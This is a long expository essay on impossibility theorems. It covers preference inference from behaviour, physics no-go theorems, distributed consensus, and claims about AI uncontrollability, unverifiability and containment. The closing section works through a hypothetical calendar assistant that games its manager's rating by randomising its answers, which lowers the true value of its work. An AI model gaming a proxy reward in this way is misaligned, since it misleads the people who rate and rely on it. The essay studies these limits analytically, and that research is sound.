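By Proposition 8, the complexities of (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) differ by at most about the complexity of two sign reversals, because those reversals turn one pair into the other. This includes the pair that we would consider correct.

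Both propositions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the four conversions, to the three degenerate pairs and to the mirror image, lengthens the shortest program for any pair by more than *c* bits, and *reasonable* if we feel that *c* is low enough. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Ordinary programming languages plausibly qualify, since finding a maximum takes only a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best value so far. But we could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. Proposition 7 would then need a huge *c*, which would make it uninformative. Such a language offers little help, though, because its designer would already have to know the correct pair.

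Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising running time as well as length does not help. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy does. The greedy pair looks slow because its planner has to consult the policy once for every possible action, but if planners can read the reward function's code, a greedy planner can detect that the function is only a wrapper around a policy and run the policy once. Limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is tiny, and limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude the indifferent pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a hybrid would still pass, such as a pair that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

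### The step that rests on a conjecture

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs are close to minimum complexity, but not that they are simpler than the correct pair. A simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. If the correct pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones were ten bits longer, Occam's razor would favour the correct pair and Proposition 7 would still be true.

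Conjecture 9 is meant to close this gap. It holds that in a reasonable language, the complexity of any *reasonable* pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann don't try to prove this. They point out that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem, since an algorithm could then search for the most reasonable pair. They instead offer three arguments for the conjecture.

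"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues first that human irrationality is more complicated than it feels. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair of preferences and decision process has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It has to do the same for every other bias. The degenerate pairs contain none of this information because they treat the person as never mistaken, or always mistaken to the same degree.

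This shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the simplest program that reproduces the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by simulating something very like a person with wants and biases. Physicists rely on simplicity even though a similar argument would seem to rule it out, since the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe are also complicated. The two cases differ, however, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up already covers what the person would do in any state, so predicting her does not require splitting it into wants and biases.

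Their next argument is stronger and draws on evidence that people divide behaviour into wants and mistakes in different ways. In a 1984 comparison, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People in a 1974 experiment disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects what people report about their own values. If two thoughtful observers can split the same person's behaviour differently, choosing one split takes information that is not in the behaviour. It is unclear how much information is needed, though, and a few bits would not support the conjecture.

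Finally, they point out that philosophers, economists and others have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences without finding one. They fairly call this "indicative — though not a proof". So a record of failed attempts supports part of a paper that most readers know for an impossibility theorem. If someone found a simple rule that extracts people's biases from their behaviour, it would cast serious doubt on Conjecture 9 but would not affect Theorem 1.

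Part of the case against simplicity holds without the conjecture. Proposition 8 covers the correct pair, however complex that pair is. "She wants to lose weight and tries to get what she wants" and "she wants to gain weight and tries to avoid what she wants" take programs of almost the same length, and there is no reason to expect the true one to be shorter. Mirror-image pairs like these therefore support the paper's title better than the degenerate pairs do, although they are less memorable.

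The paper itself blurs these grades a little. Its early "Informal simplicity theorem" states that degenerate pairs are less complex than the reasonable pair, and only a later section makes clear that this part is a conjecture. Citations blur the grades further. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Armstrong and Mindermann with showing that it is impossible to learn a reward function and a behavioural model together from one data set, given a preference for joint simplicity. That sentence omits both the condition on the language and the conjecture.

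### Normative assumptions

Despite their results, Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a small set of normative assumptions and learn the rest from data. People judge one another's wishes and failings every day and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share assumptions of this kind that they did not get from observing behaviour.

A game of poker illustrates how looking inside an agent could reveal preferences that its behaviour leaves open. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as though he has that hand. Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of the probabilities. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large sum, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These aims are exact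 opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet. If we could look inside Alice and found a procedure that estimates her chances of winning from the cards, and bets when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If the procedure instead estimated her chances from Bob's behaviour, and bet when they were below one half, we would conclude that she wants to lose to him.

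Theorem 1 remains true but doesn't apply to an observer who can also examine the procedure that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this approach works only if we know what the parts of the procedure refer to. That is easy when a programmer has labelled a variable "Bob's behaviour", and much harder in a brain.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used only behavioural data but added assumptions about the planner. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI system that attributes this to a taste for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. To avoid assuming a particular bias in advance, they tried to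 learn the planner from data. They accept Theorem 1, so they looked for a few mild assumptions that would make this possible.

They start by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and they keep the planner simple. These restrictions still leave open whether the person is pursuing a reward or avoiding it, because someone who always maximises one reward function behaves exactly like someone who always minimises its negative. So they try adding one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

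They tested both options on simulated people moving around small grids, with a neural network as the planner. The twelve kinds of simulated person included some who gave in to nearby temptations, some who were too confident about risky routes, and noisy versions of each. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner collects when it plans with the inferred reward function.

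| What the method assumes | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The observer knows the reward function in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and learns the planner from them | 89.5% |
| The planner starts near optimal, then the method learns planner and reward function together | 86.4% |
| Nothing; the method learns planner and reward function together from scratch | 2.6% |

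The last row is close to an experimental demonstration of Theorem 1. The score was 2.6 percent for each of the twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the planner accounted for all of the behaviour and the reward function captured nothing about preferences, much as in the indifferent pair. Yet this method was also the best at predicting what people would do, so a researcher who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that recovered the least about what people wanted. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this method predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal person's moves, against 63.6 percent for the method that started near optimal.

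The successful methods show that mild assumptions can be enough, at least for simulated people on grids. Shah and colleagues are also cautious about these methods because their neural planners were only approximate. When the person was optimal, the neural planners recovered about 87 percent of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98 percent. This loss was larger than the gain from learning the person's biases. Better networks than those available in 2019 could remove this limit, but they could not overturn the result in the last row.

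An irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone must pass close to a hole to collect one of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour does not reveal her preference. An optimist heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference, but only to an observer who knows that she is an optimist. The obstacle in Theorem 1 is therefore ignorance of the planner, not irrationality itself.

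### How wrong the assumption can be

If some assumption about the planner is unavoidable and no assumption about people is exactly true, we need to know how much error the inference tolerates. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. They asked when a reward function inferred by assuming the wrong planner still has the same best policies as the true one.

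An observer who assumes that a person acts optimally cannot allow for any mistakes, but one who assumes noisy rationality can allow for some. The second observer will correctly identify the best policies as long as, in every state, the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. A dieter who gives in to cake two evenings out of five meets this condition, so the observer will correctly infer that leaving the cake is better for her. The condition fails for a dieter who gives in every evening, because her most frequent action is the wrong one. The method therefore fails for people with settled bad habits, whom an assistant might most want to understand.

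If the inferred reward function has to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. Errors about how much she discounts the future, or how her actions affect the world, can also lead to the wrong best policy. Discounting matters a lot in dieting, because the pleasure of cake is immediate and the weight comes later. Skalse and Abate note that these results require an exact match, and that a small error in the discount rate might do little damage.

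In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the assumed planner is wrong. They use a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies in the same order. They find that very mild errors in the assumed planner can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also think it will never be realistic to build a model of human behaviour without any errors.

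These results limit the way around Theorem 1 that Armstrong and Mindermann proposed. They do not extend the theorem itself, because the observer in them has already assumed a planner. The theorem shows that a normative assumption is needed, and the results of Skalse and Abate mean that the assumption has to be nearly right, in ways that are hard to check. This is a weaker obstacle than an impossibility result, because someone could get around it with a better model of people or by accepting rough answers about a narrow set of decisions.

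### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a standard model of noisy rationality and points out that every policy that gives each action at least a small probability is explained by some reward function. This is an instance of the second half of Theorem 1. Suppose the woman eats the cake on 95 percent of evenings. In the simplest version of the model, the odds between two actions are the exponential of the difference in reward, so eating must be worth ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, more than leaving the cake. The method gives this number whether she loves cake or can't resist it. The number is well defined and fits her behaviour perfectly, but it need not reflect what she wants, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumed planner is the right one.

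Travel researchers have the same difficulty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling routes and daily activities, warns that a learned reward function can absorb people's beliefs and constraints when the model leaves these out. If a driver avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed, a model that leaves out her beliefs will represent her as disliking the bridge. The review holds that a good predictive fit is not enough to support claims about behaviour without further assumptions.

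Researchers have made more progress on the older ambiguity, where the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments let an observer transfer the inferred reward function to new environments, even without identifying it completely. However, the demonstrations come from an expert, and a person who plans badly in all the environments would still mislead the observer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require an optimal expert and works with a set of feasible reward functions.

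*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions the framework that Armstrong and Mindermann share with the methods they criticise. It considers *assistance games*, in which an AI system treats a person's utility function as unknown and defers to her corrections while it learns, but assumes that she has one. Theorem 1 makes the same assumption when it writes her behaviour as *p*(*R*). If people do not have a fixed reward function, there is no correct pair of planner and reward function for the observer to find, and a better assumption about the planner would not supply one. This objection is philosophical, not a proof, but it affects what an assistant should do. The woman may want cake at eight in the evening and wish at nine that she had not eaten it, and someone would have to decide which preference counts.

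## What a valid impossibility proof still leaves open

The objection that people have no fixed reward function challenges how Armstrong and Mindermann's proof represents a person, but leaves every step of the proof intact. Physicists have argued about their own impossibility theorems on similar grounds since the 1930s, and we can now see what became of some of the goals those theorems seemed to rule out.

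In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher Dardashti (2021) used this history to work out what such a theorem can justify. He starts by noting that mathematicians rarely disagree about what a proof implies, while physicists and philosophers have disagreed for more than eighty years about what John von Neumann proved in 1932.

### Five parts and four ways out

Physicists call an impossibility theorem a no-go theorem. On Dardashti's definition it has five parts:

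- the goal, which is what researchers hope to achieve;
- physical assumptions, such as the conservation of energy;
- the mathematical structure that represents those assumptions, along with the tools of the proof;
- the framework of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a simplified model;
- background assumptions, which the proof does not use but which its outcome may contradict.

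A no-go result exists if and only if the physical assumptions, represented by a particular mathematics within a particular framework, have a consequence that contradicts the goal or the background assumptions.

An impossibility theorem establishes a contradiction but doesn't determine how to resolve it. Researchers can give up the goal, reject a physical or background assumption, move to another framework or replace the mathematics. They tend to give up the goal, because nobody has reached it yet and everything else looks like established physics. Dardashti thinks giving up the goal is usually premature, since it treats the rest of the theorem as certain.

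The other parts vary a lot in how well supported they are. Experiments support the conservation of energy, but some physical assumptions are there only because the proof needs them. People mostly choose a framework for convenience. The mathematics is especially hard to test, because an experiment can show at most that one structure is too limited to describe what happens. That doesn't count against more general structures, and nobody has a complete list of those to test.

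The goal also needs to be stated carefully, as it did with the calendar assistant. John Bell's best-known theorem, for instance, counts against replacing quantum mechanics with a theory in which causes act only locally. Dardashti points out that this doesn't rule out an ordinary computer reproducing the same statistics.

### Symmetries that would not combine

Dardashti's main case comes from particle physics. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of nature the same. *External* symmetries act on space and time, for example by moving or rotating a whole experiment. *Internal* symmetries change what a particle is. For example, swapping protons for neutrons makes no difference to the strong force that holds nuclei together.

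We can always combine the two kinds of symmetry trivially, so that the order in which we apply them never matters. But the proton and neutron would then have the same mass, and their masses differ slightly. If the order did matter, by an amount *c*, then in one simple version the squared masses would differ by *c*², which might explain the gap. Physicists also hoped to place particles with different spins in one family, as they had with particles of different charges.

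Their failed attempts led to theorems. In 1964, McGlinn showed that the combination must be trivial if the larger structure contains only the two original symmetries and if the internal one is unaffected by rotations and changes of speed. O'Raifeartaigh relaxed these conditions in 1965 and found combinations that were mathematically possible but physically unreasonable. One of them needed more than four dimensions of space and time.

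Coleman and Mandula went further in 1967 by working with the *S-matrix*, which describes how particles scatter when they meet. Their theorem has five explicit conditions, including that there are finitely many types of particle below any given mass and that any two particles scatter at almost all energies. Under these conditions, only the trivial combination is possible. One physicist objected in 1969 that such theorems had no physical relevance, and another answered him in 1971. Apart from this exchange, according to Dardashti, the theorem ended attempts to combine the two.

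The theorem also relied on an assumption not among the five. Coleman and Mandula represented symmetries by *Lie algebras*, in which two operations *A* and *B* combine through *AB* − *BA*, which measures how much their order matters. In a *graded* Lie algebra, some operations combine through *AB* + *BA* instead. Mathematicians had known about graded Lie algebras since the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem.

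Three groups then used this structure to do what the theorem seemed to forbid:

- In Moscow in 1971, Yuri Golfand and his student Evgeny Likhtman were trying to explain why the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right.
- In Kharkov in 1972, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov wanted to explain why the neutrino seemed to have no mass.
- Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, working at the physics laboratory CERN, extended a two-dimensional symmetry from string theory to four dimensions, in a paper published in 1974.

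Supersymmetry relates particles with integer spin to particles with half-integer spin. *50 Years of SUSY and SUGRA, circa 1974-2024, and Future Prospects* (2026) describes the Moscow version, in which two of the new symmetry operations combine to give a shift in space and time.

None of the three groups' first papers mentions Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino addressed the conflict in a later footnote, explaining that their algebra was not an ordinary Lie algebra. Castellani (2025), in *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry to Supergravity*, gives the theorem more credit, arguing that it was so precise that it suggested a unique way around itself. That way around is easier to see in hindsight. Golfand did recall an interest in no-go theorems, but the other two groups reached the answer through the neutrino and string theory.

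Few people noticed the early work. *The discovery of supergravity and its early development* (2025) reports that the Moscow paper attracted almost no attention in the West and that Golfand lost his job in 1973. In *Supersymmetry Then and Now*, Zumino recalls that he and Wess knew nothing of either Soviet group.

The exception also turned out to be narrow. In 1975, Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius proved that supersymmetry is the only graded Lie algebra of S-matrix symmetries consistent with relativistic quantum field theory. *Cambridge Lectures on Supersymmetry and Extra Dimensions* (2010) describes their result as a generalised Coleman-Mandula theorem that allows the new operations but excludes more complicated ones. Neither theorem establishes whether nature has this symmetry.

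### Von Neumann's proof and its critics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how likely each measurement result is. A *hidden variable* would be a fact about a particle, missing from the theory, that fixes the result in advance. For decades, many physicists believed von Neumann's 1932 proof had ruled out hidden variables.

Electron spin gives a small version of the argument. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let *X* and *Y* be the spins along two perpendicular directions. Their sum, *X* + *Y*, is √2 times the spin along the diagonal, so measuring it gives +1.41 or −1.41. Nobody can measure *X* and *Y* together, so measuring their sum takes a separate experiment. The average of the sum still equals the sum of the averages. In a beam of electrons whose diagonal spin is always +1, for example, *X* and *Y* each average 0.71, and *X* + *Y*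 is always 1.41.

Von Neumann assumed that averages add up in this way for every group of particles. Suppose hidden variables exist, and take a group of electrons that share the same values of them. Every measurement on this group has a fixed result, so the average is that result. The results for *X* and *Y* are each +1 or −1, so they can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, but a measurement of *X* + *Y* should give 1.41 or −1.41. Under von Neumann's assumption, no such group can exist.

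In 1935, the philosopher Grete Hermann objected to the assumption. She argued that quantum mechanics implies the addition rule for the whole beam, but not for groups of electrons picked out by some new feature. Assuming the rule for those groups means assuming that no such feature exists, which is what the proof was supposed to show. Bell made the same objection in 1966. A hidden-variable theory needs the averages to add up only when all the groups are combined. For our beam, it is enough if *X* is +1 for about 85 percent of the electrons and −1 for the rest, and likewise for *Y*.

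According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored Hermann's refutation for nearly thirty years. In 1963, Jauch and Piron still called the proof she had refuted an "early and rather decisive answer", although David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952.

Some philosophers think the critics misread von Neumann. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, considers the proof valid and its conclusion modest. On his reading, von Neumann showed only that a hidden-variable theory must break with the quantum rule that operators on a Hilbert space represent physical quantities, and the addition rule merely defines what *X* + *Y* means. He adds that leading physicists understood this in the 1950s and didn't think Bohm had proved von Neumann wrong. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already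 defines the sum, so the addition rule is a real constraint that a hidden-variable theory may reject. This seems right, although it leaves open what von Neumann meant to claim. The two sides mainly disagree about which assumption a hidden-variable theory has to give up, and the proof doesn't settle that.

Bell also proved a better theorem, which applies the addition rule only to quantities that can be measured together. He then questioned that proof too, because it assumes that a measurement's result doesn't depend on what else is measured at the same time.

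### Agreement among computers

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves a theorem about computers that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one value. Several databases, for example, may have to decide together whether to record a payment or discard it.

The theorem assumes that every computer runs a deterministic program, which always does the same thing in the same situation. Messages always arrive but can take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect whether another computer has stopped or is just slow. Under these conditions, if even one computer might stop, no program can guarantee that the others will ever decide.

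The proof calls a state of the system *bivalent* if it could still lead to either decision, and it has two steps:

- Some starting state is bivalent. If none were, there would be two starting states that differ in only one computer's value, one bound to end in 0 and the other in 1. Suppose that computer stops immediately. The others cannot tell the two states apart, so they make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
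- From any bivalent state, the system can deliver whichever message is due next, perhaps after some others, and still be bivalent. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and nobody decides.

In this run, no computer actually stops. The possibility that one might is enough to prevent a guarantee.

Fischer and colleagues did not think they had shown that the problem was unsolvable in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or the weaker goal that the computers finish with probability 1. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a randomised protocol that met the weaker goal. He could do this before their journal article appeared because they had issued the result as a report in September 1982.

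In Ben-Or's protocol, a computer that sees no clear majority tosses a coin to choose its next value. If five computers all toss coins, they agree by luck one time in sixteen, so the chance that they never agree in a hundred such rounds is below 0.2 percent. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero. The protocol drops the premise that programs are deterministic and slightly weakens the goal, but it still guarantees that two computers never decide differently.

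The computer scientist Nancy Lynch, one of the three who proved the theorem, later looked at how people used it. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) describes designers who learned that their system could not do what they had believed. They kept the project and corrected their claims about it. Lynch also reports that her own guesses about whether a task was possible were wrong about half the time, so she and her colleagues alternated between trying to prove a task impossible and looking for a way to do it.

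### Four strengths of theorem

Impossibility theorems also differ in how much they exclude, and the differences are easy to miss when a survey reduces them all to "impossible".

Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a theorem that applies to 18 directions in four-dimensional space. These form nine sets of four perpendicular directions, and each direction belongs to two sets. Suppose we want to mark each direction 0 or 1 so that every set contains exactly one 1. Adding up the 1s in all nine sets must give nine, but it must also give an even number, because each direction marked 1 is counted twice. No such marking exists, so no amount of searching or computing power will find one. The theorem does not rule out Bohm's hidden-variable theory, but *No-Go Theorems* (2013), a blog post that shares its title with Dardashti's paper, warns that people often take it to rule out all hidden-variable theories.

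Some impossibility proofs show only that no procedure handles every case. No method using just a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but a right angle is easy, since half of an equilateral triangle's corner is 30 degrees. The agreement theorem likewise shows that each program has at least one endless run, but not how often such runs occur. Such a proof may matter little to someone who needs to handle only certain cases or can accept an occasional "don't know".

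**No fast procedure exists if a hardness assumption holds.** The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve it quickly for every large map. This would follow from P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Even if P ≠ NP, quick methods may exist for small maps or for routes that are nearly the shortest. Lynch's survey also includes limits on the resources a method needs that don't depend on an unproved assumption. For example, deterministic computers that must tolerate *t* faulty ones need at least *t* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case, even when messages arrive on time.

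**Some impossibility proofs show only that one kind of evidence cannot settle a question.** Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is an example. A person's policy is the same under every explanation of it, so observing the policy cannot show which explanation is right. Baker, Gill and Solvay found a similar obstacle for P and NP. They described two imaginary settings, one where P = NP and one where P ≠ NP, and any argument that treats computers as black boxes would apply equally in both. Such an argument therefore cannot settle the question in our world, but one that examines how computers work might. These theorems are useful because they identify what additional evidence to look for.

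One theorem can fit more than one of these descriptions. Lynch traces all the proofs in her survey to one idea, that a computer that sees the same thing in two situations must act the same way in both. In the agreement theorem, the computers lack the evidence to tell a stopped computer from a slow one. Reliable limits on message delays would supply that evidence.

### Mathematics or physics

There is a good argument for treating alignment theorems like pure mathematics. Programs are mathematical objects, so a theorem about all programs applies to real software with much less translation than a theorem about particles needs. Some alignment theorems also leave little room for a way around them through more general mathematics. Coleman and Mandula chose one structure when a more general one existed, but Armstrong and Mindermann already allow every possible planner, and their proof is short enough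 to leave little room for a hidden step. If an alignment theorem is of this kind, trying to get around it without changing its premises is like trying to trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler.

Like proofs in physics, impossibility proofs in alignment depend on how well their formal terms match the world. People state alignment goals in ordinary words, such as doing what users intend, but a theorem needs a formal substitute, such as a reward function. No proof can show that the substitute is a good one. The dispute over the no-free-lunch theorems was similarly about whether to weight all problems equally, not about the derivation. Even the agreement theorem, which is entirely about programs, depends on the claim that messages in real networks can take any length of time. Hermann made a similar point in 1935, when she wrote that whether physicists will one day make more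 precise predictions is a different question from whether the existing formalism could express them.

The comparison with physics seems to fit more alignment theorems, because few of their goals were mathematical to begin with, but that does not make the theorems weak. Dardashti supports his view with other theorems that physicists got around, such as a 1981 result against simulating certain particles on a grid, which they avoided by adding a dimension to the grid. He does not count the theorems that nobody has got around. He also says only that no-go theorems are unreliable reasons to stop research "at first". Each time people replace an assumption and run into a new contradiction, the original assumption gains support. A theorem that has survived many such attempts should therefore discourage researchers more than a new one.

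Even a real way around a theorem may be of little use. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete proved that two computers cannot reliably exchange messages over a link that loses data if they have only a fixed number of packet labels. The proof assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case. Attiya and colleagues found a method that works without this limit, but later messages need more and more packets, so the link keeps getting slower.

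## Impossibility claims about alignment, tested against their premises

Physicists got round the Coleman-Mandula theorem through an assumption missing from its list of conditions. In AI, many readers never see such a list, because the theorems circulate under one-word names such as "unverifiability" and "uncontrollability". Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty of these results and sorted them by what causes the impossibility:

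- *Deduction* covers limits on what anyone can prove or compute, such as the halting problem.
- *Indistinguishability* covers cases where different causes produce the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result on preferences is in this group.
- *Induction* covers cases where limited experience fits many models, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.
- *Trade-offs* cover sets of desirable properties that nothing can have all at once.
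- *Intractability* covers tasks that are possible in principle but take too much time or memory.

The survey's table also shows whether anyone has proved each result. Several entries get a "no", including Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Five more get a "yes" but are marked as lacking a rigorous proof, and three of those are the survey's own new theorems.

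Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. One example is Yampolskiy's own theorem on the uncontrollability of AI. It concerns *explicit control*, where an agent carries out every order literally, and its proof uses an order that undermines itself, much like "disobey this order". Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof covers people, and even a person's control over herself. Because it applies equally to a well-behaved employee, it reveals little about AI in particular. Likewise, the argument that advanced AI cannot explain its decisions rests on the assumption that only a mathematical proof counts as an explanation.

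The table lists Armstrong and Mindermann's result as proven without mentioning that part of it depends on a conjecture, so readers still need to check the theorems themselves to see what they rule out.

### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, asked whether people could contain a superintelligent AI by checking programs before they run. A harm checker would decide whether a program will harm people when it runs on a given input, and a controller would block the program if so and otherwise let it run. They proved that no harm checker can be right about every program and every input.

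The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can build a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

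Suppose *T* searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful step deletes the manager's diary. Mathematicians have wondered since the eighteenth century whether such a number exists, but no one has found one or proved that there are none. The harm checker would have to settle whether one exists before it could approve the program.

Nobody disputes the proof, but people disagree about how much follows from it. The theorem covers only controllers that let every harmless program run, so it doesn't apply to a controller that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a controller would block the prime-number program, which matters little, but it would also block some useful programs.

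The theorem is also about all programs, while developers need to check the one they have built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system is correctly implemented.

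Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume a superintelligent AI must be able to simulate any program, so checking it would mean checking all programs. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of program, such as those for train scheduling, but think these classes are too limited for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that developers can build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People could also simulate any program with pencil and paper, but we don't usually call them unpredictable in principle.

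The theorem depends on this assumption, which is harder to dismiss now that AI agents write and run their own code. But a developer can limit how long each piece of code runs, and running a program for a million steps is enough to find out whether it finishes within a million steps. Predicting what the program's output will do to people remains hard, but the theorem does not address that difficulty, because its proof treats harm as a single labelled operation that a program either performs or does not.

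Alfonseca and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a harm checker will at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. Similarly, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results in general rule out 100 percent guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic ones attainable. The headline of the Max Planck Society's announcement of the Alfonseca study, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is far stronger than the study's own conclusion.

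In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem and look for systems it does not cover. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always finishes. If inputs are *L* bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2^*L* of them and pass every output to a *judge*, a program that approves or rejects it. At a million inputs a second, checking takes about 13 days for 40-bit inputs and about 40 million billion years for 100-bit inputs.

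Melo and colleagues therefore suggest putting the judge inside the system. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fallback that the judge approves. For the calendar assistant, the fallback might be "ask the manager". The system then satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody has checked the network. But the system is only as good as the judge, and they say defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

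A network that produces one reply always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the network until it judges the task complete may never finish. Even if a judge approves each reply, it has not approved the whole run. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They say that halting makes alignment checkable in principle but does not make a system aligned. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes a stronger claim.

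Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a check covers one fixed system at one moment. If a system can rewrite itself in any way, no algorithm can determine from its current safety whether the next version will be safe, because this is again a form of the halting problem. But a developer could let the system adopt only versions that pass the original test. Gumbau Mezquita discusses safeguards of this type and argues that each gives up the freedom to self-modify, the speed of the check or the exactness of the guarantee. The preprint's conclusion that nobody can certify a general AI as lastingly safe depends heavily on counting open-ended self-modification as part of general intelligence.

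Other results concern how long it takes to check systems that people can check in principle. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of a policy is *coNP-complete*, even with some tolerance for error. For problems in this class, one bad input proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that the answer is yes. If P ≠ NP, no method solves all of them quickly. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a related result by Agarwal from the same year. Deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which process each input in a single pass, and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

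Yao's assumptions include that these are worst-case results and that the system can fit any pattern of yes and no on a large set of inputs. Particular networks may be much easier to check than the worst one, and Yao notes that the tool Reluplex has shown promise on specific, bounded problems. CSER's advice to write programs in a form that is easy to verify also applies here.

### Rewarding a stand-in

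Even a developer who could check a system perfectly would need to know what to check for. Developers usually train on a *proxy*, such as a rating, that stands in for what they want. In 2022, the year after the survey marked Goodhart's law as unproven, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a version of it. As Großmann summarises the theorem, optimising a proxy reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

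Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward *unhackable* if no switch between available policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. When the available policies include all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

Suppose the calendar assistant can answer a request in three ways. The true reward is 1 for proposing another time, 0.6 for declining and 0 for accepting. The proxy, the manager's rating, is 1, 0.2 and 0 for the same answers. Both rank the answers in the same order, so an assistant that always gives the same answer cannot raise its rating by switching to one with a lower true reward.

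An assistant that chooses at random can raise its rating while lowering the true value. Always declining has a true value of 0.6 and a rating of 0.2. Proposing another time with probability 0.4 and accepting otherwise has a true value of 0.4 and a rating of 0.4. Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the rating and reduces the true value by a third.

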